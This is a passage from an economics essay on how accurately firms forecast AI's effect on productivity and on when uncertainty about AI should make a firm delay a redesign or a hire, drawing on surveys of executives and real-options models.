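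Executives also know different things. Yotzov and colleagues argue for surveying senior executives because nobody has the information to predict what AI will do across the whole economy, but executives know their own part of it. If that is right, much of the disagreement is useful local knowledge, and averaging thousands of answers combines it. The effect of directors' age casts some doubt on this. Firms with older directors expected less from AI than similar firms in the same industry, and were less likely to use it. Older directors may have better judgement about fashionable technology, or they may have had less contact with AI. Baslandze and colleagues cite an experiment in which firms changed their beliefs about AI after learning about its productivity potential, so at least some firms had lacked facts that mattered to them.

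The remaining possibility is that executives make different guesses about what AI will be able to do. Their answers fit this explanation, since they nearly agree about the past three years and differ widely about the next three. But their answers would also differ if they agreed about future AI and only had different plans for using it. The distinction affects how much to trust the average. Mistakes particular to each firm, such as misjudging how quickly its staff will learn, tend to cancel out across thousands of firms. But firms will all be using much the same AI systems, so if most executives misjudge those systems in the same way, the average will be wrong too, and surveying 9,000 executives instead of 6,000 won't correct it.

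The surveys cannot separate the explanations because they ask only for the final effect on sales per employee. Suppose a firm thinks there is a probability $p$ that AI will be able to do its routine work reliably within three years. It expects a gain of $g_1$ if that happens and $g_0$ if it does not, so its overall expectation is

$$\mu = p\,g_1 + (1-p)\,g_0.$$

Two hypothetical accounting practices both expect no gain if AI remains unreliable. One gives reliable AI a 25% chance and expects it to raise revenue per employee by 6%. The other gives it a 75% chance but expects a gain of only 2%, because its clients would demand most of the savings. Both therefore expect an average gain of 1.5% and would tick "less than 5%" on the survey, even though they disagree sharply about how likely AI is to become reliable. The first practice is also less sure of its gain, with a standard deviation of 2.6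 percentage points against 0.9 for the second.

If a new model proves reliable at the work, the first practice's expected gain rises from 1.5% to 6%, while the second's rises only to 2%. To predict which firms will respond to the next advance in AI, researchers would have to ask every executive how likely AI is to reach the same stated level of ability and what gain they would expect if it did.

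## Are firms' expectations about AI accurate?

Researchers can check executives' forecasts in three ways. To check for *bias*, they compare the average forecast with the average outcome. To check *responsiveness*, they test whether firms that forecast more than others go on to achieve proportionately more. To check *coverage*, they compare how often outcomes fall inside the ranges firms gave with how often the firms expected them to.

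Forecasts can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. Suppose four firms forecast their sales growth, each giving a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Firm | Forecast | 80% range | Outcome | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | −1% to 1% | 1.5% | No |
| B | 2% | 1% to 3% | 2.5% | Yes |
| C | 4% | 3% to 5% | 3.5% | Yes |
| D | 6% | 5% to 7% | 4.5% | No |

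The average forecast and the average outcome are both 3%, so the forecasts are unbiased, and an economist who wanted only the average could rely on them. But firm D forecast six percentage points more growth than firm A and achieved only three points more. Half of the outcomes fell inside the executives' ranges, when about four-fifths should have. Four firms are too few to establish that the ranges were too narrow, but the same pattern across thousands of firms would show that executives were much too sure of their forecasts.

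### How well firms forecast sales and staff numbers

Executives' forecasts of ordinary business outcomes are fairly unbiased. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) uses SBU data and finds that managers did not overestimate sales growth on average. Baslandze and colleagues compared finance chiefs' year-ahead forecasts with what their firms later reported, averaging the answers within 14 industries for each year from 2022 to 2025. The averages matched closely for revenue, prices, wages and unit costs. But finance chiefs did not foresee how quickly conditions would change in the strong recovery of 2021, and a sudden advance in AI could make their forecasts wrong in the same way.

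Yotzov and colleagues also plot a decade of sales and employment growth in the American and British panels against national statistics. The lines move together, which is good evidence that the panels resemble the wider economy. The chart can't show whether firms' forecasts are biased, because it plots reported growth, not forecast growth, and because the researchers rescaled the panel figures to have the same average and variance as the official ones.

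They test the forecasts themselves by grouping firms according to the growth they predicted and plotting each group's average growth a year later. One chart covers nearly 36,000 forecasts of sales growth, and another nearly 41,000 forecasts of employment growth. Each has a line of best fit,

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta f_i + e_i,$$

where $f_i$ is a firm's forecast, $y_i$ is its actual growth and $e_i$ is the part of the outcome that the line leaves unexplained. The slope $\beta$ is 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. Yotzov and colleagues describe the forecasts as accurate and say that this increases their confidence in what the same executives predict about AI.

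The forecasts are informative, since worthless ones would produce a slope of 0. But a slope of 0.49 means that a firm that forecast ten points more growth than another grew only about five points more on average. Chance can't explain why the slope is below 1, because with so many answers the 90% confidence interval for sales runs only from 0.48 to 0.51. The charts also make individual forecasts look more accurate than they are. If a chart groups 36,000 forecasts into 20 dots, each dot averages about 1,800 outcomes, and the large errors of individual firms cancel out.

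A slope of about a half could arise in at least two ways. Some of the variation in forecasts may be noise from rounding, guesswork or a misread question. If $s_i$ is the forecast that a firm's information really supports and $n_i$ is unrelated noise, then

$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(n)},$$

and a slope of 0.5 means that half of the variation is noise. Alternatively, firms may overreact to real information. If every firm exaggerates its distance from the average by a factor of $k$, the slope is $1/k$, so a slope of 0.5 means that firms exaggerate twofold. Barrero found some overreaction of this kind. Managers were too optimistic after good news about their firms and too pessimistic after bad news.

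Unlike noise, overreaction to the same piece of news would not average out across thousands of firms.

Either explanation would change how to read an individual firm's forecast about AI. Suppose the winter survey's average expected productivity gain of 1.4% is right and the slope for AI, which nobody has measured, is also 0.5. Firms expecting a 7.5% gain would get about 4.5% on average ($1.4 + 0.5 \times 6.1$), and firms expecting no gain would get 0.7%. The overall average would still match the forecast, but differences between firms would be, on average, half as large as their forecasts imply.

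### Ranges that are too narrow

Executives do worst on coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within their predicted ranges. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) uses ten years of Duke University's survey of finance chiefs, which later became the CFO Survey. The executives gave a range for the next year's US stock market return, with a 10% chance that the return would fall below it and a 10% chance that it would fall above it. The return should therefore have fallen within the range 80% of the time, but it did so in 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

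If returns follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side. The executives' ranges caught only 36% of outcomes, which corresponds to 0.47 standard deviations, so the true spread was about 2.7 times what they had stated. Barrero found a larger gap in sales forecasts, where errors were about four times as large as managers' probabilities implied. On the same assumption, an 80% range would catch only about a quarter of outcomes.

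Finance chiefs have no special knowledge of the stock market, but Ben-David and colleagues found that those who were overprecise about it were also overprecise about their own firms. Their ranges missed actual market returns most often when markets were most uncertain. Executives lowered their worst cases at those times, but not by enough. If they forecast AI the same way, their ranges will widen as the technology becomes harder to predict but will still be too narrow.

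Overprecision can lead a firm to make the wrong decision even when its average forecast is right. Ashby's partners expected a gain of 1%, 2% or 3% from the $250,000 redesign, and on those figures committing at once was better than first paying $40,000 for a trial. If the true spread is four times as wide, with possible outcomes of −2%, 2% and 6% and the same probabilities as before, committing at once still earns $50,000 on average. Running the trial first earns $147,500 on average, because it lets Ashby avoid a $550,000 loss in the bad case. Relying on their original estimates, the partners would skip the trial and earn almost $100,000 less on average.

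Ben-David and colleagues found the same tendency in real firms. Those with more overprecise executives invested more and borrowed more.

### Reported gains and implied gains

Researchers can easily check a firm's sales forecast against its actual sales. But no firm's accounts show what sales would have been without AI, so to check a forecast of AI's effect, researchers must also ask executives to estimate the effect afterward, and those estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked.

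The CFO Survey asked about AI's effects in two ways. Finance chiefs estimated its effect on output per worker directly, which gives the *reported* gain. They also estimated its effects on revenue and on employment, from which Baslandze and colleagues calculated an *implied* gain:

$$\Delta \ln(Y/L) = \Delta \ln Y - \Delta \ln L,$$

where $Y$ is revenue, $L$ is the number of employees and each $\Delta$ is the change that the executive attributes to AI.

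| Average gain due to AI | Reported | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, looking back | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026, looking ahead | 3.0% | 1.8% |

A forecast of a typical 1% gain for 2025 would have been too low by the first measure and too high by the second. The difference is wider at the median than at the mean. The median CFO expected AI to raise output per worker by 1 to 5% in 2026, but the median implied gain was zero.

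Baslandze and colleagues think delay is a likely reason for the gap. Staff may already finish tasks faster while the firm is still experimenting and learning, so the extra revenue arrives later. They note that the gains firms reported for 2025 closely match the gains implied for 2026 in all four broad sectors they studied. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives in the same survey. An executive who overrated AI's benefits in 2025 would also tend to expect the revenue to appear in 2026.

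The delay explanation can be tested. If revenue follows the reported gain by about a year, finance chiefs' answers looking back on 2026 should imply a gain of around 1.8%, and their answers looking back on 2027 should imply about 3.0%. If the implied gain stays near 0.6% while the reported gain keeps climbing, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

Managers' reports about AI may also reflect wishful thinking. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma describes a study of American listed companies over five years, based on financial reports, AI announcements and millions of employee reviews. Managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity, whereas employees' feelings about AI were strongly associated with it. However, managers of listed companies have more reason to sound optimistic in front of investors than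 finance chiefs have when answering a Federal Reserve survey. Employees may also write angrier reviews of companies that are already doing badly, so the association doesn't necessarily mean that resentment lowers productivity.

Other surveys make it less likely that executives exaggerate across the board. At about the same time as the CFO Survey, American executives in the SBU estimated AI's effect on *sales* per employee at less than 0.3% over three years, and 91% reported no effect. If executives were simply enthusiastic about AI, they should have overstated this effect too. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who reported larger gains over the past three years than executives did. Executives were more optimistic only about the future, expecting a gain of 2.3% over the next three years, while employees expected 0.9%.

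Many executives probably take "output per worker" to mean how quickly people work, and "sales per employee" to mean money. If so, both answers could be honest, and the gap between them may never close. An accounting practice whose staff finish reconciliations in half the time has raised its output per hour, but if its clients demand lower fees, as KPMG did of its auditor, the faster work won't bring in more revenue, next year or later. For a firm deciding whether AI will pay for itself, the gain implied by sales per employee is the safer measure of what it has achieved so far.

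The answer categories may also explain part of the gap. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.6% and cut its staff by 0.6%, the firm could fairly answer "little to no change" to both questions, which implies a gain of zero. Its output per worker would have risen by 1.2%, which falls in the 1 to 5% category, and the researchers would record that as 3%. This can affect only firms where AI changed both revenue and staff, so it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

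### Adoption forecasts that events overtook

Firms also forecast whether they will use AI, and researchers can check these forecasts sooner. In the winter survey, 69% of firms in four countries used AI and 75% expected to use it within three years. By the summer, 78% of the nearly 9,000 firms surveyed already used it.

Adoption in the original four countries must have risen quickly, although their firms had expected a rise of only six points in three years. If it had stayed at 69%, and those countries supplied about 6,000 of the 9,000 answers, adoption in the three countries that joined in the summer would have had to average about 96% to account for the rise. Even American firms had reached only 78% in the winter. Giving each country equal weight lowers the required average only to 91%.

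The change looks less uniform in surveys that put their questions to the same population more than once.

| Survey | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Bank of England panel | 61% (February–April 2025) | 71% (November 2025–January 2026) |
| Texas, Dallas Fed | 59% (May 2025) | about 67% (December 2025 and May 2026) |
| United States, Census Bureau | about 18% (December 2025) | 17–20% (December 2025–May 2026) |

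The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 313 Texas firms used AI in May 2026, the same share as in December. The Census Bureau's much larger survey also shows little change in early 2026. In December, its respondents expected adoption to reach 21% within six months. The highest reading by early May was 20%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, so American firms in that survey had not underestimated their adoption. Most of the surprise in the summer figures probably came from outside the United States.

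The Census figure for the United States is less than a quarter of the SBU's. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three American surveys and notes that each targets different respondents. The Census Bureau counts every business equally, and most businesses are tiny, while Yotzov and colleagues give more weight to firms with more employees. Size does not explain the whole gap, since only about 37% of the largest firms in the Census survey (at least 250 employees) reported using AI. The SBU question also lists specific technologies, from text generation to robotics, which may remind executives of uses they would otherwise leave out.

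Firms decide whether to adopt AI, so adoption should be one of the easier things for them to predict, but the decision is often a small one. For example, the supplier of an accounting practice's bookkeeping software might add an AI assistant. The practice could then truthfully report in the next survey that it uses AI, even though the partners haven't changed their plans. Many of the firms that expected to use AI also expected it to make no difference to their productivity, so adopting AI faster than they predicted is weak evidence that their productivity forecasts are too low.

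### Most people underestimated AI itself

Forecasts of AI's abilities and sales have been tested more clearly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

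Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

Firms that take their view of AI from the news or from general opinion may therefore have underestimated it too. Two experiments provide some direct evidence of this. In one, tax advisers underestimated how much of their work could be automated, and in the other, firms underestimated how much their competitors would invest in AI. However, Todd's scores cover what AI can do and how much revenue its makers earn, but not how much their customers gain. That revenue is what customers spend, and they could spend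 more than anyone expected and still gain little.

An executive could also make both mistakes at once. Suppose the practice that gave reliable AI a 25% chance and expected it to raise revenue per employee by 6% should have put the chance at 50% and the gain at 3%. The average gain is 1.5% either way, so a test for bias would not detect the errors. But the partners would have underestimated the chance of reliable AI and overestimated its value to them, and if AI did become reliable, they would get half the gain they had planned for.

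### What researchers can score, and when

The Bank of England collected the first three-year forecasts of AI's effect on productivity from its panel between February and April 2025, so they can't be checked until early 2028. Those from the winter survey can't be checked until the end of 2028 or the start of 2029. Researchers can't test the forecasts early by seeing whether firms have a third of the predicted effect after one year, because the survey asked only for the three-year total. A firm that forecast a 1.5% gain may have expected nearly all of it in the third year.

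The one-year forecasts in the CFO Survey will give the earliest check. Once finance chiefs report on the whole of 2026, researchers can compare the results with the executives' forecasts of a 3.0% reported gain and a 1.8% implied gain. They should use the same measure for the forecast and the outcome, because comparing the forecast reported gain with the actual implied gain would make executives look far too optimistic even if they had been right.

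When executives grade their own forecasts, the result depends on their opinion of what AI has done, and company accounts could help with this problem. Yotzov and colleagues already match the British panel to filed accounts. In 2028 they could test whether the firms that expected most from AI in 2025 had raised their productivity by more than similar firms that expected little. The comparison would need to allow for the growth that firms had forecast from all causes, because some of those that expected most from AI would have grown faster anyway.

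Neither the four-country survey nor the CFO Survey collected probabilities for AI's effects, so their data can't show whether firms were too sure of their forecasts. In 2028 researchers could count how many firms ended up in the category they chose. But if 60% did, researchers still couldn't tell whether the firms had been too sure, because they wouldn't know whether the firms had been 60% or 95% sure.

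Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on employment have changed rapidly, which is a warning sign about their accuracy. The average went from a loss of 0.7% in the winter to almost no change in the summer. The mix of countries also changed, but the shift still suggests that many firms would be unwise to give narrow ranges for their forecasts.

Even if firms give probabilities, one round of forecasts will not be enough to judge how often outcomes fall within their ranges. If AI improves much faster than expected before 2028, that one surprise could push thousands of outcomes outside firms' ranges and look like thousands of separate mistakes. Ben-David and colleagues could draw firmer conclusions because their ten years of surveys covered both good and bad markets. To do the same for AI, researchers would have to ask for probabilities over short horizons and repeat the question every few months.

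## When should uncertainty make a firm wait?

An executive with well-calibrated probabilities for AI's effects must still decide whether to act on them this year. The usual advice is to invest if the expected payoff exceeds the cost. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in 1994, showed that if a firm cannot get its money back, the cost should include the value of the option to wait, which the firm gives up by investing.

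### A redesign the firm cannot undo

Suppose a workflow redesign costs 100, none of which the firm can recover. The redesign pays 180 if AI proves good at the work and 40 if it does not, with equal odds. Acting now is worth

$$0.5 \times 180 + 0.5 \times 40 - 100 = 10.$$

The firm could instead wait a year, see how good AI is, and go ahead only if the answer is favourable. If it is not, the firm spends nothing. With a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

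$$\frac{0.5 \times (180 - 100) + 0.5 \times 0}{1.1} \approx 36.$$

The redesign has a positive average payoff if the firm starts today and a much higher one if it waits until next year. The result depends on the spread of the payoffs, as it did for Ashby and Birch. A second redesign has the same average payoff but a narrower spread.

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if AI proves good | 180 | 120 |
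| Payoff if it does not | 40 | 100 |
| Average payoff | 110 | 110 |
| Value of acting now | 10 | 10 |
| Value of waiting a year | 36 | 9 |

With the narrow spread, the redesign covers its cost even in the bad case. The firm would go ahead whatever it learned, so waiting only delays the average gain of 10 by a year, and it should act now. With the wide spread, waiting is worth 36, of which 9 is that same delayed gain and 27 comes from avoiding a loss of 60 half the time.

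The wide spread also lowers the maximum cost at which the firm should redesign immediately. Based on averages alone, the firm should invest at any cost below 110. If it can wait, it should invest today only if the cost is below about 52.

Let $G$ be the payoff in the good case, $B$ the payoff in the bad case, $I$ the cost, $p$ the chance of the good case and $r$ the discount rate. If $B$ is less than $I$, the value of acting now minus the value of waiting is

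$$p\,(G - I)\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+r}\right) - (1-p)(I - B).$$

In the example, waiting delays the firm's gain by a year, which costs it 3.6 on average, but avoids an expected loss of 30. If the good payoff rose from 180 to 300, waiting would still be better, worth 91 compared with 70 for acting now. If the bad payoff rose from 40 to 95, acting now would be better, because the firm would have little to lose. In 1983 Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, used the term "bad news principle" for the idea that whether a firm waits depends on how bad the bad case is.

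The model leaves out any benefit the firm would have earned in the first year. Acting now would be better if the redesign earned more than 26 this year and waiting meant forgoing those earnings for good. For the accounting practice's $250,000 redesign, that threshold would be about $66,000.

The model also assumes that a year is enough to settle the question. Suppose the firm only gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. Waiting is then worth 17 instead of 36, and it beats acting now as long as the hint is right more than about 59% of the time. But the question may change while the firm waits. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes argues that uncertainty usually subsides as conditions stabilise, whereas uncertainty about AI evolves with the technology. By the end of 2027 the partners may know whether the models of 2026 could do reconciliations, but they will then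 be wondering about the models of 2029, so a firm that waits until it is sure may never commit.

### A hire the firm cannot easily reverse

The same arithmetic applies to hiring, because firms pay to recruit and train people and often pay again to let them go. Suppose a new hire is worth 60 to the firm if AI does not take over the work and −40 if it does, with equal odds. Hiring now is worth 10. Waiting a year and hiring only if AI has not taken over the work is worth $0.5 \times 60 / 1.1$, or about 27.

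If the firm compares only average outcomes, it should hire when it sees at least a 40% chance that the job will survive. If it can wait at no cost, it should hire now only if it is at least 88% sure that the job will survive. An executive who thinks AI probably won't replace a junior employee could therefore still be right to postpone hiring one.

*Heterogeneity in the Effects of Uncertainty Shocks on Labor Market Dynamics* (Choi, Furceri and Yoo, 2024) describes Nicholas Bloom's 2009 model of firms that face such costs. In the model, a firm hires only when business is clearly good and fires only when it is clearly bad. Greater uncertainty widens the range in between, where the firm does neither, so both hiring and firing fall. These changes have opposite effects on employment, but in practice it tends to fall because people keep leaving and firms put off replacing them. Uncertainty about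 AI should therefore reduce vacancies without causing a wave of layoffs.

The assumption that waiting costs nothing this year is less realistic for a hire than for a redesign, because someone has to do the work in the meantime. The firm should hire now if leaving the job unfilled would cost it more than 17 in lost business or overtime. A temporary worker could do this year's work while the firm waits to decide.

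Long training times also weaken the case for waiting. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that uncertainty can increase investment when projects take a long time to complete, because a firm that waits for good news must still complete the project before it benefits. The same reasoning applies to the practice's three juniors, who would take years to become seniors.

### When the firm should move first

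Waiting loses its advantage if the firm can undo its decision cheaply. The practice's subscriptions cost $30,000 a year, or $2,500 a month. If the partners cancelled after three months, they would lose $7,500 and some staff time. If the software proved useful, they would have had nine extra months of it by the end of the year. The possible loss is too small to justify a delay, and firms usually buy AI through subscriptions like these.

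Waiting is also a poor choice if the firm can learn only by using the technology. Suppose the partners could not learn from the news or a supplier's demonstration whether AI can handle their clients' files. After a year of watching, they would face the same odds as before, and the value of waiting would fall from 36 to 9, slightly less than the value of acting now. But if a trial costing 10 would reveal the answer within the year, running it and then deciding would be worth 26. The firm could pay up to 26 for such a trial before committing at once became the better choice.

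In Tewari's model, a trial also improves the firm's ability to use AI, and it is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that improvement exceeds the trial's cost. A polished demonstration that teaches the staff nothing they could use with the next model is worth very little, but a trial may be worth a lot if they work out how to measure errors and which client files need a person's judgment, since they can still use that knowledge when the software changes.

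Tewari finds that a firm may have more reason to hold back when it expects AI to improve faster. A firm that deploys a system today benefits from only part of later progress, because replacing the model may mean redoing the integration and the checks. In one example, full deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the firm expects next period's AI to be 80% better than today's.

| Share of later progress the system captures | Deploy now | Pilot first | Wait |
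|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The firm should deploy now if it can easily swap in new models, and run a pilot if it cannot. Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real returns. The practical point does not depend on those numbers. The partners could ask their consultants how much of the work the firm would have to pay for again when a better model arrives, and learn as much about when to redesign as they would from another forecast of AI progress.

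A firm that waits can also lose clients to competitors who redesign first. In the original example, waiting remains better until those competitors have taken 58 of the 180 that the redesign would pay in the good case, or about a third. Some firms may gain more from investing when they expect competitors to invest, which economists call strategic complementarity. For these firms, the threshold is easier to reach. An accounting practice whose clients rarely switch can wait longer.

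### What falling prices add

Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fall 13-fold a year, which strengthens the case for waiting. In January 2025 a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another could do it for 0.04 cents. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, and by about 32% a quarter two years later. A firm that needs the newest abilities therefore saves the most by waiting a few months.

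Suppose a fifth of the redesign's cost of 100 is a one-off bill for AI, such as processing ten years of client records, and the rest is consultants and staff time. If the AI bill fell 13-fold in a year, the redesign would cost about 82, and waiting would be worth 45 instead of 36. With the narrow spread, waiting would be worth 26 instead of 9, so even a firm with little doubt about AI should wait. A firm may therefore delay because of falling AI prices rather than uncertainty.

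However, the saving applies only to what the firm would have paid up front. A firm that redesigns now and pays for AI as it uses it will also benefit from next year's prices, unless it has tied itself to one supplier or model. Most of the cost of a redesign is people's time, which is not getting cheaper the way AI is.

Prices may also be falling more slowly for a typical buyer. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compares listed prices with the measured ability of the models on sale. Adjusted for quality, the price per token (the small chunk of text suppliers charge by) fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, although the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's estimate. Roodman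 and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models. At Zhu's rate, waiting would be worth 40 in the example, which is still more than 36, but the gain from waiting would be much smaller.

### One doubt, two effects

The accounting practice's decisions turn on the same unknown. If AI proves good at the first pass, the redesign pays 180 and the hire loses 40. If it does not, the redesign pays only 40 and the hire gains 60. Going ahead with both today is worth 20. If the practice first finds out which case it is in, it will redesign or hire, but not both, and its plan is worth

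$$\frac{0.5 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 60}{1.1} \approx 64.$$

The practice should therefore pay up to about 44 for a trial that would settle the question, and postpone the redesign and the hire while the trial runs. As its uncertainty grows, it should try AI more and hire less. An outsider who saw its AI spending rise and its recruitment stop might conclude that AI had replaced the juniors, even though AI had not yet done any of their work.

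The spread can also affect the two decisions differently. If the partners become more hopeful about the best case for AI but do not change their view of the worst case, the possible loss from the redesign does not grow, so the bad news principle gives them little new reason to delay it. But the best case for AI is the bad outcome for the hire, so the same change gives them more reason to delay hiring.

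### Do uncertain firms hold back?

The best test of whether uncertainty changes what firms do comes from New Zealand and concerns uncertainty about the economy, not AI. For *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions* (2022), Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion had interviewers telephone the managers of about 4,000 firms in 2021. The managers described their plans for the next six months, gave their highest and lowest forecasts of economic growth, and estimated the probability that growth would fall in the upper half of that range.

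The researchers then randomly divided the firms into four groups. They told one group that professional forecasters expected growth of 4% on average, and another that the forecasters' optimistic and pessimistic predictions were about 3.1 percentage points apart. A third group heard both facts and the fourth heard neither. All the managers gave five possible growth rates with a probability for each, as SBU members do. Six months later, about half of the firms reported what they had actually done.

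Information of any kind made most managers more certain. On average, it reduced the variance of their growth forecasts by about 4, compared with an average variance of about 5 among firms that received no information. The three messages changed managers' expectations and uncertainty by different amounts, so the researchers could separate the effect of expectations from the effect of uncertainty.

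| Outcome over six months | Effect of one more unit of variance | Average effect of the information, through lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, compared with plan | −0.6% | about +2.5% |
| Price of main product, compared with plan | −0.1% | about +0.4% |
| Sales growth | almost −1 point | nearly +4 points |
| Chance of investing in major new technology or opening new facilities | −2 to −2.5 points | +8 to +10 points |

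Firms were randomly chosen to receive the information, so the differences are good evidence that uncertainty itself changed behaviour, but their size is harder to believe. Only 12% of firms had planned to invest in major new technology, so an increase of 8 to 10 points is very large for a sentence or two heard over the telephone. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study of listed US companies, in which an equally unusual rise in uncertainty reduced employment by about an eighth as much. They suggest that small private firms may respond more because they find it harder to borrow. In their own data, firms with fewer than ten workers changed employment more than four times as much as firms with over 30.

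The information hardly changed managers' expectations for their own sales, and the effects remained when the researchers controlled for managers' beliefs about sales. This doesn't fit well with the simple model of waiting, in which uncertainty matters only through the firm's own payoffs. Most of the firms also became less uncertain, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when uncertainty falls. Managers had said beforehand that they would respond more strongly to a fall in uncertainty than to a rise, so a sharp rise in uncertainty about AI might reduce hiring by less than these figures imply.

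The New Zealand firms made some cuts when they were uncertain, but they spent more on advertising, which a firm can stop at any time. Managers who were "extremely uncertain" also valued what they heard from customers, suppliers and other firms about 10% more than they would have if they had been "quite uncertain". This fits the prediction that uncertain firms will pay to learn, though the study did not offer anyone a trial of a new technology.

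Fiori and Scoccianti (2021), in *The Economic Effects of Firm-Level Uncertainty*, used Italian data that cover a much longer period. They took managers' expected, highest and lowest sales growth from an annual Bank of Italy survey and matched the answers from 1996 to 2018 with company accounts, for an average of more than 900 firms a year. They measured uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, which had a median of 8 percentage points. In 2005, when managers also gave probabilities, the gap accounted for 88% of the variation in the standard deviation calculated from them.

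Fiori and Scoccianti predicted each firm's uncertainty from its sales, expectations, debts and industry, then tracked what firms did when their actual uncertainty differed from the prediction. When uncertainty was one point higher than predicted, growth in total hours worked fell by about 0.13 points in the same year. Firms cut investment later, by about 0.6% after one year and 0.8% after two, and they built up cash in the meantime.

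They then estimated the effects of changes in the worst case and the best case separately. When the worst case fell by one point, growth in hours fell by 0.22 points and investment fell by about 0.9% a year later. When the best case rose by one point, neither changed by a statistically significant amount. The bad news principle predicts this pattern for firms that find it costly to shrink.

The Italian evidence is weaker on cause and effect because firms were not randomly assigned to become uncertain. A manager may lower the worst case after hearing something about the firm that the researchers' controls miss, and would then have cut back anyway. Using each firm's uncertainty two years earlier to predict its current uncertainty should reduce this problem. When the researchers did this, the fall in hours remained but the estimates for investment became less clear. The study does show that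 a firm's uncertainty has a half-life of about two years, so the model's one-year wait may be optimistic even for ordinary business risks.

Firms also seem to respond to how easily they can reverse a decision. Choi and colleagues compared industries across many countries and found that after a rise in uncertainty, firms employed fewer people but did not reduce the average hours of those they kept. Changing someone's hours is easier to reverse than hiring or firing. Employment fell more in countries with strict employment protection, where a mistaken hire costs more to undo.

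*Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* finds the same preference for flexibility in a US Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 manufacturing plants. More uncertain plants invested less and added fewer workers, but they rented more equipment and used more temporary staff. These correlations don't prove that uncertainty caused the switch. Still, an AI subscription is more like a rented machine than a new production line, so a plant manager who is unsure about next year has the same reason to prefer it.

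## Does uncertainty about capabilities hold back AI investment?

The CFO Survey asked firms that had spent nothing on AI in the past year, just over 40% of its sample, why they had not invested. Each firm could choose several answers, and Baslandze and colleagues also report the results by firm size.

| Reason for not investing | All | Under 500 employees | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not yet mature | 42% | 41% | 48% |
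| Staff not trained to use it | 36% | 37% | 32% |
| Privacy | 36% | 36% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge of AI's capabilities | 33% | 33% | 39% |
| Not applicable in the industry | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Too expensive | 18% | 17% | 26% |
| Bias | 14% | 14% | 3% |

With three less common reasons included, the shares add up to 222%, so the average firm ticked more than two reasons. A firm that ticked both capabilities and privacy might have avoided AI because of privacy alone, in which case learning what AI can do would not have changed its decision.

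Large firms appear more concerned about capabilities than small ones, but very few large firms had stayed out of AI. Their percentages match a group of 31 firms, in which 39% is 12 firms. If two of those 12 had not ticked the box for capabilities, the gap would have disappeared. The other differences by size are based on equally few answers.

The answers also give a rough upper limit on how many firms did not invest because they did not know what AI could do. A third of the non-investors is about 14% of all the firms surveyed. If not knowing had been the only obstacle for all of them, removing it would have raised the share investing in 2025 from 59% to about 72%. The real effect would probably have been smaller, since many of these firms will have had other reasons too.

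The upper bound does not include any uncertainty behind the most common answer, that AI is immature. However, some executives may have chosen that answer because they were sure a better product would arrive next year.

### Firms that answer "don't know"

In the third quarter of 2024, the Bank of Italy asked firms with at least 50 employees how important AI was to their business. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) report in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* that 11% were already using it, 28% intended to within two years and 33% called it unimportant. Another 27% chose "Don't know, don't want to answer", which combines firms that were unsure with firms that didn't want to answer.

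These figures are now out of date. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, describes the closest more recent survey, which the European Central Bank ran in December 2025 with about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. About 70% of euro-area firms used AI to some degree. Italy and Ireland had the lowest rates, not far below 65%. Italian adoption must have risen by less than the two surveys suggest, because the later one counts even very infrequent use.

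The European survey asked firms that used AI moderately, rarely or not at all what held them back. The most common answer was a lack of skills (25%), followed by privacy and ethical concerns (19%), incompatible systems (19%) and the view that AI was not useful to them (16%). Only 13% named distrust of AI's results, and 9% thought the costs exceeded the benefits. The shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that each firm gave one main reason. Doubts about AI's output therefore seem less important when firms have to choose one reason than when they can give several.

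Distrust was most common, at 23%, in information technology and research, the sector with the largest share of heavy AI users. Firms there probably know AI better than most, and their distrust may come from having seen it fail. The best model, for example, failed on nearly a third of its attempts at audit workpapers. A fact sheet about AI's abilities would do little to remove this distrust.

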